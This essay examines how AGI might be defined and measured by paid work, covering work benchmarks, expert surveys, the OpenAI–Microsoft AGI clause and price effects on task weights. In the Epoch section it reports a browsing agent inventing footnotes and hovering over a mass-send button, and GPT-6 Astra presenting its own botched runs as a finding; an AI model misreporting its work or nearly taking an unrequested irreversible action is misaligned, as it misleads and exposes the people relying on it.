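The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded projects that involve working with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. They acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the remote work the index leaves out.

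### An employer's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to get AI to do its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), its researcher Anson Ho describes starting with three tasks from his own job. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built a working website for an economic model, but many of the site's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho, after giving it about forty comments, would still rather have rewritten it from scratch.

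The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. OpenAI's browsing agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the newsletter to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Epoch then turned this exercise into a larger test. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Epoch had given six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that graders held the work to the same requirements as an employee's. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it met all of them, and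 would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report like this might meet many of the requirements, but nobody could use it until someone noticed the mistake and reran the experiment.

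By November newer models had done better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects from a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

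A score of zero tasks makes the models seem less useful than they are. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks is a reasonable way to keep a test difficult, but it means the score doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

### Running a shop

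Each of these tests ends when the machine hands in its work. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried a longer assignment, which Anthropic described in *Project Vend*. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It decided what to stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers' messages, while people filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

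The model got simple decisions wrong. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let employees talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It kept making similar mistakes, where a person might have learned from the first one. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job. In a second phase with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

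Profit has the advantage over the other measures that no grader has to decide whether the work was good enough. Suleyman's $1 million test has the same advantage. But one shop is a very small sample, and its customers were AI company employees who enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. Its loss of around $200 is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would run a shop elsewhere.

### Why the scores differ so much

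The results vary partly because each group tested whichever models were current. Three OpenAI models were given more than one of the tests, so their scores allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | GDPval | JobBench, harder half | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 38.9% | not available |
| GPT-5.5 | not available | 42.7% | 6.3% |

GPT-5 scored more than twenty times as high on GDPval as on the Remote Labor Index. Differences in supporting software explain only a little of the variation in the table. GPT-5 was run on JobBench with a different program from the other two, but switching GPT-5.4 to that program lowered its score by only about four points.

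The length of the work probably matters more. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. A long project leaves more room for mistakes, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. But the projects in the Remote Labor Index also differ in kind. Many involve video, architecture or games, and agents were bad at checking whether their work looked or functioned right. They might have done better on a long project that was mainly writing, so we can't attribute the whole gap to length.

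The scores also measure different things. Epoch's 82% for Fable 5.2 is an average over requirements, while the Remote Labor Index counts only projects that a client would accept. Given ten tasks, one machine might meet 82% of the requirements on each, while another does eight tasks perfectly and produces nothing for the other two. The first has the higher average, but an employer could hand over eight tasks to the second and none to the first. So an average of partial successes can't simply replace a(i) in the formula for S.

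Missing context lowers scores further. A GDPval request spells out what the professional wants and where to find the information, which a manager often doesn't do. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. In a real office, some of this is a problem of access rather than ability. A new employee who couldn't read the company's files or ask a colleague questions would also struggle, and a machine that could do both might do much better than its test score suggests.

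Professionals are also responsible for noticing things that nobody has mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a task in which a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale were delayed.

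Teamwork hardly appears in these tests. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people, as well as those that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes client contact and team projects. Both leave out work with other people because it is hard to repeat the same meeting for every machine tested. But talking with clients and witnesses is part of a paralegal's job, and a test based on documents can't show whether a machine could do it.

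The choice of tasks can matter as much as the grading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that selecting work by its share of GDP is a mistake, because AI companies will earn most of their early revenue in a few fields where the best models are worth their price. Their test covers 11 of these fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the test came out in November 2026. The test may be a good way to follow the most advanced models, but it measures "most economically valuable work" less well than GDPval does, since people in government and insurance do a great deal of that work.

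Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals on GDPval soon after the test's release, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Ho attributes this gap to the tidy, self-contained tasks that researchers need in order to run benchmarks quickly and often. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They seem right that slow adoption proves little about what machines could do. The failures on whole projects and on Epoch's own tasks are much better evidence for Ho's view, because in those tests people gave the work to machines and couldn't use most of what they got back.

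### How much paid work the tests cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much of the economy such tests cover. Mercor, which makes some of them, collected 29 tests of realistic work and had an AI model match each test question to the tasks in O*NET. It counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. By this measure the tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%, and reach 208 of 923 occupations. Weighting by time gives a slightly higher figure, but Americans still spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

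The tests reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 occupations for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. They cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any done by legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could plausibly help with both. Mercor calls the results provisional and says that its list of tests is incomplete and so must understate coverage. It also left out tests that the best models have already mastered, and limited the number from any one field, mainly because there are so many for software. The true coverage could therefore be well above 10% of hours, though it would have to be several times higher to reach half.

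The tests' coverage matters because the definition is about *most* work. Suppose the tests cover a fraction *c* of paid work and a machine succeeds on a fraction *p* of that. If nothing is known about the rest, S could be anywhere from c × p to c × p + (1 − c). With 10% coverage and an 80% success rate, the range is 8% to 98%. The tests would have to cover more than half of all paid work to show that S is above one half without assuming anything about untested work.

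Researchers could narrow the range without testing everything, just as pollsters predict a national vote from about a thousand people. If they drew 1,000 tasks at random from all paid work, with each task's chance of selection proportional to its pay, the share a machine could do would estimate S to within about three percentage points. Existing tests instead use tasks that fit in a file, that a stranger can grade, and that need no colleague or client. The work they leave out is probably harder for machines on average, so a high score on GDPval is likely to overstate what the same model could do across the economy. Tests that drop the tasks machines have mastered understate it.

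Nilsson's version would take even more work to test, because it counts whole jobs. GDPval grades five tasks per occupation, which is enough to estimate an overall average but too few to judge any one job. If a machine succeeded at four of five tasks drawn at random from an occupation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of that occupation's tasks it could do would run from about 28% to 99%. The full vocational exam for each job that Muehlhauser proposed would be more informative, but nobody has built exams for the whole list.

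A work-based definition therefore gives a usable benchmark, but only in a limited form. Researchers can turn paid work into tests, and the results are specific enough to show a large improvement within a year. But no existing test measures S, and a company that announced AGI based on one would be extrapolating from selected desk tasks to the whole economy. Testing a random sample of all paid work would be expensive, though less so than it sounds, because testers could give a language model without a robot a zero for jobs like roofing and dishwashing without running those tests.

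## What counts as passing, and who decides

Suppose testers drew a random sample of all paid work and found that machines could do 60% of it. Somebody would still have to decide whether 60% is enough, how good the work has to be, and whether the cost matters. People using almost the same words have set very different standards for passing. For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the standard.

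### Choosing a threshold

To turn "machines can do people's work" into a test, someone has to decide how much of the work machines must do, how well and at what cost, and whether they must already be doing it or only be able to do it.

A law firm might pay a paralegal $200 to review a contract, while a machine's review is about as accurate but costs $300, including a lawyer's check. The machine passes if its work only has to be as good as a person's, but fails if it has to be better or cheaper. In a city where a paralegal's review costs $400, the same machine would meet the cost standard. A standard that includes cost therefore depends partly on local wages, and machines will tend to meet it later in poor countries than in rich ones.

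The cost of a machine's work is also easy to misstate. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. OpenAI president Greg Brockman argued at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that customers want to know the price per task instead, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. OpenAI says Astra outperforms its predecessor on software engineering tasks at roughly 57% lower cost per completed task. The price per task is the right figure to compare with a wage, as long as it includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

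Nilsson counted work that could be automated, whether or not it had been, so his score doesn't change if a law firm keeps a paralegal because clients like talking to her. One advantage of counting only work that has been automated is that employers have already judged the machines and risked their own money on that judgment.

In the formula for S, the choice between "most" and "all" sets the threshold for S, and the other choices determine when a(i) equals 1. Even with only two options each, the four choices give 16 different definitions. The Charter definition settles only two of them, with the words "most" and "outperform".

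### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, show how much wording can matter. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, asking in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

One version of the survey question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so work counts as automatable even if people still do it.

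Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for every task, but not until 2116 for all occupations.

This is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given year. The forecasts instead put full automation later, as they did in the earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the 2016 survey put full automation 122 years away.

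| Year of survey | Every task (50% chance) | All occupations (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Some respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have pictured employers actually replacing people, despite the instruction not to.

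The disruption explanation seems the weakest, since it requires researchers to expect decades of lost progress. Thinking through particular jobs seems more likely to matter. Anyone who pictures a surgeon will probably also picture an operation going wrong, but people can easily agree that a machine will one day do "every task" without picturing any of them. When respondents named the jobs that would last longest, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work. They chose healthcare jobs much less often. Perhaps people think a job is harder to automate the better they know it.

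The form of the question also made a large difference. Respondents asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that this point was 34 years away.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a much easier threshold. It defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition lets machines fail at nearly a tenth of tasks and ignores cost. Unlike the Charter, it specifies which humans machines have to beat. The respondents' combined forecast still reached 50% in 2060, almost exactly as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which used stricter wording. Changing "tasks" to "occupations", however, moved researchers'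 forecasts by most of a century.

These dates are therefore poor evidence of when any precisely defined milestone will arrive. They also now look too late. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, one unsolved since 1999, and released proofs that a computer can check, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business news site.

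The surveys are still useful as evidence of how much wording affects forecasts. Specialists gave answers 69 years apart to two nearly equivalent descriptions, so an executive who promises "AGI by 2030" has told the public very little. None of the surveys asked about the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Machines could do most economically valuable work long before they could do all of it, so neither 2047 nor 2116 is a forecast of AGI as the Charter defines it.

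### Thresholds measured in money

Under some proposals, a system passes if a buyer chooses it or if it makes enough money. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" in a 2025 podcast interview. An employer tries out a worker for one to three months without knowing whether the worker is a person or a machine. If the employer then decides to hire the worker, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann would repeat the test over a set of jobs. Once machines passed for about half of them, weighted by pay, he would say transformative AI had arrived, a term he prefers to AGI.

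This is a version of S above 50%, with an employer deciding each a(i). The employer can consider price, reliability and how the worker gets on with colleagues, which a grader with only a finished document can't. An employer who is too lenient also ends up paying for bad work. But the machine has to pass as human, as in Turing's game, so one that could review 500 contracts overnight would have to slow down to avoid giving itself away. Disguise is also hardly possible in jobs that require a body.

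In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed a million-dollar test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling products online. With no employer and very little human help, it would have to work out what people want, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Suleyman meant the test to identify what he called "artificial capable intelligence", a stage on the way to AGI.

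A profit target is easy to check but hard to interpret. Few competent shopkeepers could multiply their money tenfold in a few months, so an AI that failed might still be as good as most people. Success also depends on competitors. If a thousand copies of an AI tried to sell the same kitchen gadget, most would fail, even though they all had the same abilities. A loss can be more informative when its causes are visible. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and granting staff leave too readily.

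The largest of these thresholds appeared in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the technology news site The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, an undisclosed 2023 agreement held that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

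The $100 billion threshold is small compared with what workers earn. Chopra and colleagues use a figure of over $9.4 trillion a year for American workers, which is about $100 billion every four days. A company might make that much profit over several years from a popular chatbot, even if its systems couldn't do anything close to most jobs. The threshold could also be far too strict. If several companies sold machines that could do every job, competition might push prices close to cost and leave OpenAI with much less than $100 billion in profit.

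Under the reported wording, OpenAI's systems needed the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone might have had to judge what they could earn before they had earned it, rather than simply check the accounts. Definitions based on work involve the same choice between counting what AI could automate and counting what it has automated.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI tied their partnership to AGI from the start. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Willison, a software developer who follows the AI industry, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended if AGI had arrived.

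Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's mission, since investors could profit from everything up to AGI, but AGI itself would be too important for one company to own. Huxiu also says OpenAI's board would have decided whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI would therefore have judged the condition for regaining its own technology, using a definition that left most of the details open.

The two companies changed this in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Comparing these terms with the ones that replaced them six months later shows that a good deal of money still depended on the panel's decision.

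| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |

Under the October terms, Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods once the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. It would have kept access to the models. Microsoft would therefore have lost much less from AGI than under the original clause, but OpenAI still had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to hope for a late date. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, would have reduced the conflict by giving it part of whatever OpenAI gained.

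The panel could have rejected a premature declaration, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. The announcement also didn't say who would sit on the panel or what evidence its members would require. Independent experts have no financial reason to favour one reading of "most economically valuable work", but they would still have had to choose one. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that they might have chosen very differently.

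In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that under the new terms, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause was dead.

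Nobody had worked out what AGI meant when OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to offer its products on Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft worried that this might breach the existing contract. The companies replaced a condition that somebody had to judge with fixed dates. This is sensible for a contract, but it drops the original clause's idea that reaching AGI should change who controls the technology.

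### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

The day before the new terms, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He uses the abbreviation "AGI" twice, once in the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and once in a remark about working with "other AGI efforts", but doesn't define it.

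heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from a German technology news site, compares the statement with the 2018 Charter. The Charter concentrated on safety, long-term risk and the responsible development of AGI. The new principles have more to do with who holds power over AI and who benefits from it, and they describe AI as something that is already changing society.

One advantage of the shift is that specific commitments about access or catastrophic harm don't depend on agreement that AGI has arrived. Critics of the term had also asked for more specific goals. But the principles are vaguer where the Charter was most concrete. In the Charter, OpenAI named a typical trigger for its promise to stop competing with a project close to AGI. In the 2026 text, it names no trigger and says only that it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other developers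 to solve serious safety problems before going further.

### What Brockman said

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Reporters interpreted his words differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took him to mean that Astra qualifies as AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed a more cautious claim to the company, that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI.

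Brockman's quoted words resolve most of the disagreement. Speaking for himself, he said, "I think we're there", and left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He expected that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about now. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) quotes him adding that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as part of a broader change of mind. Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, and now thought it had come in pieces.

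When someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces his answer from The New Stack, a technology news site.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave his opinion that AGI had arrived, but declined to make it a formal declaration when a reporter offered him the chance. Horne's account fits this best. Constantin's headline is accurate about Brockman's own view, while Franzen's attribution to the company goes further than the quotations do. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, similarly distinguishes announcing an era from measuring AGI and finding that Astra had passed. The distinction is fair, but a president speaking at his company's product launch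 isn't quite speaking privately, and OpenAI got much the same publicity as it would have from a formal declaration.

It is harder to say which definition Brockman had in mind, because three news stories about the same briefing gave three different thresholds. Franzen quoted the Charter. Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", wording the company has also used. Forlini described a system that can do *all* economically valuable work *as well as* or better than people. That is stricter than the Charter in requiring all such work rather than most of it, but looser in letting a system match people rather than outperform them.

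Brockman's main example was Astra's ability to operate a computer much as a person does, moving through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. This matters for paid work because office software is built for people, and an agent that can use it doesn't need special connections to every program. But it is far from showing that Astra can do most economically valuable work. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left out GDPval, the test of professional tasks that OpenAI had built to measure such work, so the company talked about AGI without publishing a score on its own test. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly, since OpenAI may have thought the test too easy to be worth reporting.

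Outside reactions were just as hard to compare. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang also had money at stake. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

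Walsh is probably right, but his standard is that a machine should match all human cognitive abilities. The Charter requires less, because a machine can fail at many things a child finds easy and still outperform adults at most paid work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the more basic objection that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra by, so she didn't think it had achieved AGI on the public evidence. Her objection seems too strong for the Charter definition. Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it is unlikely to meet that definition on any natural reading. The objection would be much more serious for a machine that came close to meeting it.

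OpenAI's leaders didn't agree with one another either. About a week before the briefing, Altman had said that OpenAI hadn't quite reached AGI, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Huxiu, which collected these remarks, counts three answers from three executives in ten days. Altman has also called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

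### When the judge has money at stake

OpenAI's incentives could explain the timing of its statements about AGI. The company never declared AGI while doing so had contractual consequences. Just over four months after those consequences disappeared, its president said that AGI had probably arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points to another incentive, citing the Financial Times on OpenAI's planned stock listing. Investors may be more willing to buy shares in a company that seems to have reached AGI first.

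However, the order of events doesn't establish a motive. Huxiu declines to infer one, and notes that Brockman may well believe what he said. Astra was also more capable than any model OpenAI had released while the clause was in force, which is a good reason to say something new about AGI. Under the old terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early but didn't do so. This counts only slightly in the company's favour, because a doubtful declaration would have meant a dispute with its largest partner and, after October 2025, a review by the panel.

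The episode is better evidence about the definition than about anyone's honesty. Because the definition allows so many thresholds, a company can wait for its results and then choose a reading under which they pass, without saying anything false. Microsoft could equally have chosen a reading under which they fail, by insisting on cleaning, nursing and every other job a language model can't do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related complaint that AI developers define intelligence on their own terms and favour definitions that help with benchmarks or sales.

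A party can have reasons to read "AGI" both loosely and strictly. The old clause gave OpenAI a reason to read the term loosely when judging its own systems. But the Charter's promise might oblige OpenAI to stop competing if it conceded that a rival was close to AGI, so it also has a reason to read the term strictly when judging a rival's systems.

An independent judge helps only if someone has set the threshold first. Before testing its next model, OpenAI could publish which work counts, what share of it machines must do, whose performance they must beat and at what price. Outsiders could then check the claim even if they distrusted the company. Mann's test goes further by leaving the decision to employers, who bear the consequences of their own mistakes. No similar arrangement exists for the promise to stop competing, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had come close enough.

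## Why the target moves as machines improve

Publishing a threshold in advance would stop a company from choosing one to fit its results. But the target can still move if the definition weights work by its economic value, because that value depends on prices, which machines change. A task that a machine does for a few cents is worth much less than when only people could do it. A machine's share of economically valuable work can therefore fall because the machine has become cheaper.

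### How a price cut changes the weights

Suppose a law firm's clients spend as much on having contracts drafted as on meeting a lawyer to discuss them. A machine takes over the drafting and cuts its price to a tenth. Drafting could then become a smaller or larger share of their spending, depending on how much more of it they buy.

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily buyers switch between things when relative prices change. Measure each task in units that cost a dollar before the machine arrived, and let p be the price of drafting relative to meetings. Clients now buy p^(−σ) units of drafting for every unit of meetings. They therefore spend p^(1−σ) on drafting for every dollar they spend on meetings, and drafting's share of all spending is

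s = p^(1−σ) / (p^(1−σ) + 1)

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula with many tasks to model how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. The formula gives these results for the law firm.

| σ | Units of drafting per unit of meetings, at a tenth of the price | Drafting's share of spending, at a tenth of the price | Drafting's share, at a hundredth of the price |
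|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 91% | 99% |

If every contract needs exactly one meeting, σ is 0, and drafting's share of spending falls from 50% to 9% even though the machine writes every contract. At σ = 1, the larger quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so the share stays at 50%. At σ = 2, clients switch from meetings to documents so readily that drafting's share rises to 91%.

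OpenAI doesn't specify in its Charter which year's prices determine what is valuable, and the choice can change whether a machine meets the definition. Suppose a machine can do work that accounts for 60% of spending. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between that work and the rest, is 0.5 and the machine cuts the price of all that work to a tenth, the same work accounts for only 32% of spending. The machine is as capable as before and customers use it more, but it no longer does most of the work by value. To reach half of spending at the new prices, machines would have to do 76% of the work as valued at the old prices. If σ were 2, they would need to do only 9%.

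Nobody knows σ precisely. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, a value that traces back to one estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one. σ probably also depends on which tasks you compare, since a surgeon and an anaesthetist need each other, while an email can often replace a phone call.

Tasks in laboratory science seem to depend on each other. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), the economist Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the research work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics. In chemistry and biology it could rise only three- or fourfold, because physical work would limit the gains. Machines could therefore do more and more of the work in a chemistry department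 while people still did the most valuable part.

### Why the remaining human work can gain value

In 1800 most American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do today, and farms produce about 1% of US GDP, though the population is more than sixty times as large. Machines took over most of the ploughing, reaping and threshing, and food became cheap. If we weight work by its current value, the machines that replaced most of the workforce of 1800 count for almost nothing.

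Cheaper food explains only part of the fall in food's share of spending. The share would have fallen even at constant prices, because people who become richer don't increase their spending on food in proportion to their income. The formula leaves out this income effect, so farming illustrates the price effect, but we can't use it to estimate σ.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why work that machines haven't improved tends to become more expensive. His best-known example is live music. A Beethoven quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago, so their productivity has hardly changed. But concert halls have to pay them enough to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with goods such as shirts, a problem economists call Baumol's cost disease.

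*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies the idea to an economy where AI can do some essential tasks but not others. Workers move to the tasks AI can't do, where their labour is scarce and well paid, and in time more and more capital moves to those tasks too.

Korinek and colleagues estimate the wage effects of a case like this. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI automates a large part of cognitive work and no physical work. By 2030, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. In the earlier example of 100 workers, a machine could do the analysts' and clerks' jobs, which made up 66% of the wage bill. Applying these pay changes to all 100 workers would reduce that share to 56%, even if nobody changed jobs.

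Human work keeps its value in this way only while people still do something the rest of the economy needs. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, once AI can replace people across cognitive work, AI's share of that work approaches 100% and physical capital becomes the new bottleneck.

Before that point, the machines' share can move in either direction. In an economy of ten tasks of equal value, with σ at 0.5, machines that do five of the tasks at a tenth of the original price account for 24% of spending. If they take over three more at the same price, their share rises to 56%. If the price of all eight then falls to a hundredth of the original, their share falls to 29%. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models AI that improves with data, describes conditions under which automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. Capital's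 share of income then grows even though the tasks complement one another.

The tasks that make up the economy's work change too. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo say that automation takes tasks away from workers while the economy creates new ones for them. Suppose a machine can do 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks, or 60% of the work. If 30 new tasks of the same value then appear that only people can do, the machine's share falls to 46%, even though it can still do the original 60.

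*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds new tasks to a computer model of a heavily automated economy. Workers' share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, and at about 60% if enough appear to balance the automated ones. The number of new tasks is an assumption, so the model shows how much workers' share depends on new tasks but not how many to expect.

New tasks have tended to go to people first. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) cites the economist David Autor's observation that novel tasks are harder to automate than long-established ones. That rule was reasonable when programmers had to understand a task in detail before automating it. It seems less reliable for general-purpose AI, which can attempt a new task as soon as somebody describes it.

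### Freezing the list of work

One solution is to use a fixed basket, a list of work and prices that stays the same after a stated date. A company could define AGI as the point when machines can do 90% of the work in the occupations of 2025, weighted by 2025 pay. Statisticians do something similar when they measure economic growth at the prices of a base year. With a fixed basket, the contract-drafting machine stays at 50% however cheap it becomes, and new tasks can't reduce its score.

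Korinek and colleagues use a fixed set of tasks to measure progress in their extreme scenario, where AI performs almost half of *today's* cognitive work by 2030. In the same scenario, workers still receive 45% of all income, down from 60%. Hearing only one of these figures could give someone quite the wrong idea of the other.

The human standard also has to stay fixed. An accountant in 2030 will presumably use AI and may do better work than any accountant did in 2025, so the standard rises over time if machines have to outperform current workers. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* avoided this problem by using the workers of 2019 as its standard.

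A fixed basket of jobs goes out of date, as Nilsson saw with buggy whips. A basket from 1900 would include making those whips, which few people now want, but not writing software. A basket from 1800 would consist largely of farm work, much of which ordinary farm machinery can do without human-level intelligence. The Charter definition requires high autonomy, which excludes a harvester with a driver, but farmers can already buy tractors that drive themselves.

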